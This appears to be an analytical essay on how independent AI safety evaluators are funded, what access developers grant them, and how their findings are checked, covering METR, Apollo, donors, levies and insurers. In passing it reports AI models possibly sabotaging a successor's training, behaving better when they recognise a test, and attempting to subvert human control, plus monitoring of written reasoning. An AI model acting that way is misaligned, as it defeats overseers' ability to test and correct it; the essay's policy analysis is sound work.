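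Freedman of Fathom partly agrees. He told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers that rely on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He says a government could take away a lax verifier's licence. This could work if officials noticed the laxity before a disaster and were willing to act. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. They might be just as reluctant to close one of a handful of AI verifiers.

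Another reply is that some buyers have good reasons to want strict checks. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, expects large businesses to ask for audits to confirm that the models they buy work as promised and carry no hidden risks, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is plausible for faults that would hurt the buyer, such as leaking its customers' data, but less plausible for faults that would hurt other people, such as helping a stranger make a weapon.

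A public body could also assign verifiers at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make them improve. This seems too pessimistic, because verifiers could compete on accuracy instead of for customers. The public body could check their work and give the best verifiers more assignments or higher pay.

### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested such a scheme in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there that were likely to pollute heavily had to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

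The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
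- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The researchers also took independent measurements at factories under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, which is mostly dust and soot. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

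Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, and Gujarat did not have to find more honest auditors.

The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would take a factory from the middle of the range to being cleaner than about 58% of the others. This is a modest improvement, but the largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

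### Which features carry over to AI

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central pool might get much less of the benefit.

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy, since it needs only a fund and a fee schedule. Random assignment would probably have to happen within each specialism.

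Back-checks suit AI test results better than judgements about risk. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. A second AI evaluator could similarly rerun a set of hacking tasks, if the developer had kept the same version of the model and gave both evaluators the same access. But it could not check a judgement such as "low risk" in this way, because the two evaluators might disagree without either having made a mistake.

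Paying evaluators for accuracy transfers least well to AI. It works when a reading can be checked against a true value, as a soot measurement can. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a colleague about the chance of a catastrophe, the easiest way to earn it would be to guess the colleague's answer. An evaluator who noticed something everyone else had missed would lose the bonus. Pay should therefore depend on accuracy only for repeatable measurements.

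The experiment also depended on a regulator that could punish factories and even close them. Truthful reports gave the factories a reason to clean up because the regulator might act on them. Changing who pays AI evaluators would make their reports more honest, but developers could still ignore the reports if no one had the power to act on them.

### Donors

METR is the main example of an evaluator funded by donations. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and in August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in the previous six months. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years, but METR clearly has much more money than it did. It is now short of staff more than money. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite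 its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Donors have a large advantage over clients because most of them have no product that would benefit from a favorable report. They can also pay for work that no developer would commission. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as crucial to METR's ability to choose the most promising research. For example, METR did not have to bill OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack or worry about whether OpenAI would be pleased enough to pay.

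But donors influence which questions evaluators ask. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a large early grant from a group of donors, shared between METR and the research organisation RAND. METR was to test whether models could act on their own, and RAND was to focus on misuse. Both subjects matter, but neither the public nor its representatives chose them over, say, discrimination or fraud. Donors who give because they fear a catastrophe may also be more impressed by an alarming report than a dull one, and so may push evaluators towards alarm, whereas a client is likely to push them towards reassurance.

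Some donors also have money in AI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the organisations that checked them. He is not accusing particular people of bad intentions. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less.

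A donor who provides half of an evaluator's budget could close it by ending their support, while one who provides 2% has little power over it. METR names many of its donors but doesn't list how much each gives, so outsiders can't tell how much influence each might have. Publishing the amounts, along with large donors' investments in AI companies, would answer much of Bak-Coleman's criticism. An evaluator could also limit each donor to 15% of its income, which would require at least seven donors, and ask for several years of funding in advance so that nobody could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

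METR refuses gifts from frontier developers' staff, but AVERI accepts them from current and former employees who are not executives. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, but many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so METR's rule is easier for outsiders to trust.

An evaluator that only publishes research is probably better off depending on a few donors than on a few clients, but donations are a poor way to fund compulsory evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and a law can hardly require developers to undergo tests that depend on continued donations.

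### Governments

Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI. A government institute doesn't need fees from developers, and elected representatives can question the people who run it. However, it depends on the support of ministers or the president.

An administration can weaken a government evaluator even if no developer offers its staff bribes or jobs. The Trump administration reorganised CAISI, and industry sources told the New York Times that it had been "sidelined", as Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

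One way to create some distance is to use federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work for the government but are usually run by universities or nonprofits. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would have them test models against the government's classified hacking benchmarks. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they could not take money from the developers they assessed. They would report whether a model exceeded the threshold, did not exceed it, or could not be determined either way, and the director of the National Security Agency would make the final decision. The proposal suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

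This would protect the testers better from developers than from the government. The centres in the proposal depend on the Department of Defense, which could give them less work if it disliked their findings. A budget fixed by the legislature for about five years would offer more protection, particularly if the institute's director could be dismissed only for misconduct. Even this arrangement may be difficult in the United States. Siegel-Singh and her co-author Nicholas Garcia argue that recent Supreme Court decisions will leave federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. They therefore want the government to oversee private evaluators instead of doing all the testing itself.

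### A levy on developers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay for the audits, but an auditor would have no reason to please any particular developer. Siegel-Singh has also suggested that governments contribute to a funding pool.

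Anthropic has said that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources", as quoted by CNBC. This is a useful commitment to hold the company to, but it does not extend to letting the pool's managers choose Anthropic's evaluators. A developer that pays into a pool but still picks who receives the money keeps most of its influence.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would both select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

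Capital spending may be the wrong basis for the levy, though. Some frontier developers rent much of their computing power, so the spending appears in the accounts of the cloud company that built the data centre. A charge on the computing power used to develop frontier models, whether rented or owned, would be harder to avoid.

The pool should also pay the normal price for evaluators' use of the models, so that access is no longer a favour from the developer. A developer could reduce METR's free access, for example, after an unfavourable report.

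The main weakness of a voluntary levy is that contributors can leave. Suppose six developers each pay $20 million a year. If one leaves after a harsh report, the pool loses a sixth of its income, and the other five may ask why they are paying for scrutiny that a competitor avoids. To prevent this, the pool's managers might prefer evaluators who are unlikely to upset contributors. The AI Safety Fund, which several developers and philanthropists created in 2023 to support safety research, is a useful precedent for pooling money, but its contributors gave voluntarily.

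A compulsory levy would prevent AI companies from cutting an evaluator's funding because they dislike its findings. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to pay a fee, based mainly on their market value, to support the board that inspects their auditors. A company cannot reduce its fee because it dislikes an inspection. However, companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the original conflict of interest remains.

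Even a compulsory pool would not protect evaluators from pressure by the industry as a whole. All developers would like evaluations to be cheap and quick, and the largest would contribute the most and expect influence in return. This matters because the industry and the administration may soon agree on a regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded mainly by their fees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains this prospect. A public authority should set the rate and approve the budget, and developers should have no say in which evaluator gets which job.

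With those conditions, a compulsory levy seems the best way to pay for evaluations that the law requires. Like developer-pays, it makes developers pay for the risks they create, and it is the closest option to what worked in Gujarat.

### Insurers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects to schemes in which developers choose and pay their verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Because an insurer would have to pay for harm that a developer caused, it would want to know how dangerous a model was before covering it. It could hire evaluators, charge more for weak safeguards, or refuse to provide cover.

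This would make shopping around less of a problem. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer. But an insurer that charged too little to cover a dangerous model would lose money, whereas a rating agency that gave a bad security a good rating still collected its fee.

Insurers may also have reasons to invest in safety that individual developers lack. A post by the institute (LawAI) draws a comparison with fire protection. Someone who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for it, so they tend to spend too little. A company that insures the whole street saves money on every house protected. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could benefit from a test or safeguard that all of them could use.

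Insurers have done safety inspections before. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect cars and much else in Germany. Boilers exploded fairly often in the nineteenth century, so inspectors could learn which faults were dangerous and insurers could work out what to charge.

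An insurer can learn little about the chance of a rare catastrophe from a short record of losses. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year if the annual chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, and $10 million if it is 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help an insurer decide between these estimates, because the chance of ten quiet years is 99.0% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. The premium would depend on someone's judgement about the risk, so the insurer would need evaluators it could trust before it could set a price.

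An insurer also can't lose more than it has. One with $10 billion of capital would go bankrupt in a $100 billion disaster and leave others to bear most of the damage, so it would have only about a tenth of the proper incentive to prevent the disaster. And a single flaw in a widely used model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen separately.

Insurers can misjudge risk even with their own capital at stake. Before the 2008 crisis, the insurance company AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, many of them top-rated. It misjudged the risk so badly that the US government committed about $182 billion to its rescue. AIG had collected premiums every year before the losses came all at once, so Scholl's point about delayed penalties applies to insurers too.

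Insurers are struggling to cover businesses that use AI, even against more ordinary harms. They can't see which models a business runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify their customers' security.

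The American nuclear industry has a partial solution to the problem of insuring against very large losses. Operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total. The insurers inspect the plants. A similar arrangement for AI would give insurers a reason to check developers' safeguards without exposing them to unlimited losses, but the public would still carry the risk of the worst disasters.

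Insurers are most likely to pay for evaluations of harms that happen often enough to price, such as data leaks and costly software errors. The AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products, is already one of AVERI's donors. Evaluations of rarer and larger harms would need money from a levy or a government.

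## Access to the developer and control over publication

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for evidence. The developer decides which models, records and employees the evaluator can access, and it may also decide what the evaluator can publish. A developer that controls both can show evaluators only the best-run part of the company and then accurately quote their favorable report, without bribing or threatening anyone.

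Secrecy can also give an evaluator too much power. If METR announced that a model was too dangerous to release but couldn't say why, everyone else would have to judge the claim by METR's reputation. That is close to what the priesthood objection describes. Better access makes this harder to avoid, because an evaluator who has seen more of a company's secrets will usually judge better but will also be harder to check.

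### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Developers use models internally long before releasing them, and a model could do damage in that period, for instance by interfering with its successor's training. Much of the risk depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo argues that testing a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

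Evaluators have good reasons to see internal records, but a developer could send many of those records to an outside office. The case for having evaluators work in the developer's offices is that outsiders can only ask for documents they know about. Someone who works beside the engineers may hear about a failed test that nobody thought to put in a report.

Anthropic gives METR access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows it to evaluators, who give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a sensible arrangement, but the evaluators act on behalf of a public that has no say in choosing them. They therefore need to be able to show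 as much of the evidence as possible.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

The six METR employees use Anthropic's internal tools on roughly the same terms as the company's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

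Each exception has an obvious justification but could also hide something important. Without customer data, METR may learn little about how people misuse Claude in practice, although Anthropic could give it totals or anonymised examples. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. Lawyers often direct the internal investigation after a serious incident, and evaluators may not be allowed to see much of what employees write for them. Privilege does not normally cover the underlying facts, so a contract should say that logs and other ordinary records remain open to evaluators even if lawyers have used them.

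Architecture could matter because one way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This monitoring would become less useful if a developer adopted a design that did more of the reasoning in internal numbers nobody can read. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic excludes architecture from the evaluators' access because they may also work for other companies and could leak it. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic might have less reason to exclude architecture if evaluators had to wait before joining a competitor.

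Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it and METR defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

METR's team has to keep Anthropic's information from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents most of METR's experts from checking the team's reasoning against the confidential evidence. Six people who share an office and the same confidential information could easily talk each other into a mistake. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting one or two reviewers from another organisation read the full draft under the same confidentiality rules.

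METR has the most favourable terms of any Anthropic evaluator. NDTV describes a system of three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here.
- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only one so far.

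Anthropic has good reason to show new evaluators fewer secrets. The case for making them get permission to publish is weaker, because the redaction rules for the higher tiers would protect whatever they had seen. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. An evaluator in that position has a reason to write a report that Anthropic will like.

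### OpenAI's terms

A year before its agreements with the four evaluators, OpenAI had much more control over what outsiders could say. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts at the time, which required evaluators to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but an evaluator and a developer may disagree about what is accurate. The contracts' definition of confidential information included their own terms, so an evaluator who thought the terms were unfair could have needed permission to disclose them.

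METR and Redwood Research worked under a slightly looser arrangement in the summer of 2026, when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the two on site, and the researchers' company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

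Apollo got more in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as "an essential part" of the pilot. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", which means being open about what kinds of information it cannot disclose.

Apollo gets relevant code and training data for its study of whether models try to subvert human control. It can also query checkpoints (versions of a model that OpenAI saved during training) and see records of the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others.

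According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, even where it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Press accounts emphasise different parts of these terms, and both are right. UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable, while EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI may remove confidential information from the final report. OpenAI can therefore withhold damaging evidence if it is also confidential. Since almost everything inside a frontier developer is confidential, the rule gives Apollo less protection than it seems to. Apollo's main safeguard is that it can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

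OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo itself, on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. This may matter more than the redactions, because Apollo can warn readers about evidence it saw and had to leave out, but it may not know that the withheld evidence exists.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was switched off for a weekend. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

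This rule has some merit. An employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a company's formal statement is more reliable than an anonymous remark because the company can get into trouble if the statement is false. But the rule hampers Apollo most when a problem has left no written record, which is when it most needs an employee's account. It would be fairer to let evaluators publish such an account as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's response, as journalists routinely do.

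Among OpenAI's other evaluators, METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but it does not choose the run. Goodfire is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That seems fair. The work may still be valuable, but OpenAI should not count it as outside scrutiny.

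### The two arrangements compared

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms at OpenAI, so it makes the best comparison with METR at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
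| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
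| Right to publish | No veto for Anthropic | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but employees' statements need attestation or independent proof |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| If the evaluator objects to a redaction | It can say publicly whether the redaction was justified | It can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions |
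| Payment | None | OpenAI's stated policy is to offer payment that never depends on the results |

METR's terms are better than Apollo's in nearly every row. The most important difference is probably that Anthropic listed what METR cannot see, whereas OpenAI listed what Apollo can. METR can therefore normally look at a new kind of record unless it falls into an excluded category, while Apollo would have to show that the record bears on one of the agreed claims.

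But a narrow study can have advantages. Apollo has four specific claims to test, and it might reach clearer conclusions about them than six people with a general brief to look for risks. The danger is that OpenAI or the press will later cite the study as evidence about the whole company.

Both evaluators can object to a bad redaction, but readers who can't see the passage can't tell who is right. Contracts should send such disputes to an arbiter both sides trust, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, who could read the passage and rule within a week or two. They should also set a deadline for the developer's review, because a company that cannot veto a report could still delay it until interest in the model has faded. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR issued a proposal that asked for timely publication, private interviews with staff and openness about redactions.

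### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but several AI safety researchers complained in November that OpenAI was offering much less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said it would be strange to call someone an employee if they could only discuss company information with colleagues on a list.

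Under Apollo's terms, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on the list. This is a serious weakness, because an employee with something worrying to report is quite likely to be someone the company did not think to put on the list, and may not come forward if the company will hear about it. Evaluators need a way to talk to any employee in private, and employees need a written promise that the company will not punish them for it.

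OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and can use an existing process to obtain statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

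The reply makes a reasonable case for starting with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive had offered two months earlier. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, since Anthropic had already announced broader terms that OpenAI could have copied.

The criticism grew stronger in December, when Apollo itself complained about the pilot. According to EconoTimes, its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, and Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's. With two of the four organisations reporting limits on their own access, it is hard to maintain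 that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. But they were free to report them, which they might not have been under the 2025 contracts.

### A scale for how much an evaluator saw

Phrases such as "deep access" and "employee-like access" are too vague to compare. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

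Brundage and his colleagues, in their proposal for auditing frontier developers, suggest a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, given what the auditors could examine and how far they had to take the company's word for things:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems with restricted access. It resembles the better outside testing that developers already allowed.
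- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they rely less on the company's statements. They also look at how the company is run.
- AAL-3 goes further towards continuous checking and independent proof.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. It is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

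In the proposal, AAL-1 is a starting point for the industry and AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's work at Anthropic seems to be around AAL-2. METR sees a good deal of private information and examines the company's practices as well as its models. But it searches computer systems that Anthropic controls, so it would struggle to rule out a determined attempt to hide something.

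Apollo's work at OpenAI is harder to place. Apollo can examine training data and records of a model's reasoning, much more than outside testers usually see, but only for one part of the company's work. A single level for the whole project would either understate how closely Apollo looked or suggest that it had looked everywhere. Giving each conclusion its own level would be more useful. Apollo's work might justify AAL-2 for a claim about how OpenAI trained one model but provide no assurance about its other models.

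A level also doesn't indicate whether the conclusion is correct. Companies will be tempted to advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety rating, but auditors could find a model dangerous at AAL-2, or give it a clean report at AAL-1 because they never saw the problem.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic, like Amodei before it, compares its arrangement to the work of examiners inside large banks. Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The differences are large, although not all of them favour the banks' system.

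The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks in the United States. Its examiners can legally examine all of a bank's affairs without the bank's permission and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. If they find unsafe practices, the agency can order the bank to change them, fine it or remove its executives. METR has none of these powers, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

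Bank examiners also work for a public agency. Banks fund the agency through compulsory fees, but the agency decides whom to hire and promote, and its senior examiners generally have to wait a year before working for a bank they have just supervised. An embedded evaluator's employer may be much closer to the industry. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but bank examiners would not share their agency's offices with bank employees.

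Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He says six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and will spend most of their time trying to keep up.

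A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose a developer has 10,000 incident records, 50 of which reveal a serious failure, and the evaluators have time to read 200 chosen at random. They read 2% of the records, so on average they will find one of the 50. The chance that they find none is roughly 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

A report that found no problems would therefore be weak evidence that nothing was wrong. If the developer chose the 200 records, nobody could calculate the chance. AI tools can help evaluators search more of the records, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found such help unreliable.

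Having many examiners with legal powers does not guarantee effective oversight either. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades run from its London office, while more than 100 examiners from two agencies were working inside the bank. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left important data out of its regular reports to the Comptroller of the Currency. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings still unresolved. Its examiners had seen many of the problems, but their superiors had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

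Outsiders could not have complained about those warnings before the bank failed, because examiners' findings are confidential and a bank may not normally reveal them. METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, but unlike the examiners, it can tell customers, legislators and journalists what it found, and they can put pressure on the company.

Bank supervisors therefore have strong powers but disclose little, while METR publishes its findings without having any powers. A legislature could give evaluators both a right of access that a developer cannot withdraw and a protected right to publish. It should not copy the secrecy of bank supervision, which exists partly because bad news can start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. AI developers don't face quite the same danger. Some findings, such as a security flaw, do need to stay secret, but usually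 only until the developer has fixed the problem.

### What a report should disclose

METR (2026) gave an example of useful disclosure when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR had the unredacted text, assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, and tried to mark each place where its own conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see.

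Readers can also judge a developer's claim better when they know what evidence it rests on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 unable to easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of the tests for this had become too easy for the model, so the judgement depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

Disclosure can go too far if evaluators bury their findings under pages of caveats. A table at the front of the report would usually be enough. It should tell readers:

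- **What the evaluators saw.** This includes the versions of the model, the types of record and the dates they cover, the share of the records that somebody read, and how many employees the evaluators interviewed. It should also say who chose the records and the employees.
- **What the developer refused.** The evaluators should list each important request that the developer turned down, with its reason, and any employee's statement that it declined to confirm. If the details are secret, they can name the category, such as "two requests about model architecture".
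- **What the developer redacted.** Readers need to know roughly how much is missing, which rule the developer relied on, and whether the evaluators agree that the rule applied. The report should also say whether anyone outside the evaluation team has read the full version.
- **How each gap limits the conclusion.** "Our access was limited" is too vague. It is much more helpful to write "We found no subversion in the training run we examined, but we did not see the other runs and cannot say whether it occurred there." If a redacted passage contains the main evidence for a conclusion, the evaluators should say so beside that conclusion, and say whether they would still hold it without that evidence.

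## Checking whether the evaluators are right

A report can disclose every gap in its evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion, because evaluators, like all researchers, make arithmetic mistakes, write faulty tests and misread results. If outsiders cannot find these errors, the evaluators are unaccountable, however carefully a law or contract regulates their financial and personal ties.

### METR's correction of March 2026

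On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it calculated AI models' time horizons, the task lengths at which the models succeed half the time. The fix lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. On 20 March, METR (2026) published a long explanation by Alexander Barry.

METR describes a model's chance p of completing a task with an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task would take a skilled person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. METR fits h and β to the model's successes and failures. Until March, its calculation also penalized large values of β, and this penalty made the curves flatter than the data supported.

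The penalty made strong models look stronger than they were. These models complete most of METR's tasks, so nearly all their data lie where the chance of success is above 50%. A curve that falls too gently from there reaches 50% at too long a task length. For weak models, which fail most of the tasks, the same mistake tended to shorten the horizon. Together, the two effects slightly exaggerated how fast AI was improving. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold over nine months. At that rate, a 20% cut in a model's time horizon equals about five weeks of progress.

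Barry doesn't explain who found the mistake or how, which is a pity, because readers could have learned whether METR's own checks had worked. But he accepts that one clear mistake raises the suspicion of others, and he went looking for them. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, about 12 hours after the fix:

- Leaving out the 15% or so of tasks that are public cut the horizon to just over 7 hours. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.
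- Other reasonable curves cut the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
- Allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people cut it by perhaps 25% to 40%, with great uncertainty.
- Pretending that the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes cut it from 12 hours to 9, even though such a model would be strictly better. The occasional silly failure had been flattening the curve.

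Most of these results fall within METR's very wide margin of error, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of them. Critics accuse METR of bias towards making AI look more capable, so it counts in METR's favour that it published a correction, and then a list of further doubts, that made AI look less capable.

Published formulas and results let outsiders catch statistical mistakes. Gus Hamilton had already fitted METR's data with one of the curves that Barry later tried. But outsiders can't examine the wording or scoring of the private tasks, and they have no measurements to repeat where METR only estimated how long people would take. When METR (2026) expanded its test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived software tasks, which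 METR has acknowledged, and for timing a small and biased sample of its peers. Another group could easily settle the second complaint by timing different people on the same tasks, but METR would have to show that group the tasks.

### Errors in secret questions

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems used to test AI models. In June 2026 it published a new version that corrected errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

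A wrong answer key usually makes models look worse than they are, because they lose marks for correct answers. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58%. The real effect was probably smaller, since some errors would not have changed a score. But developers and journalists had been quoting FrontierMath results for more than a year.

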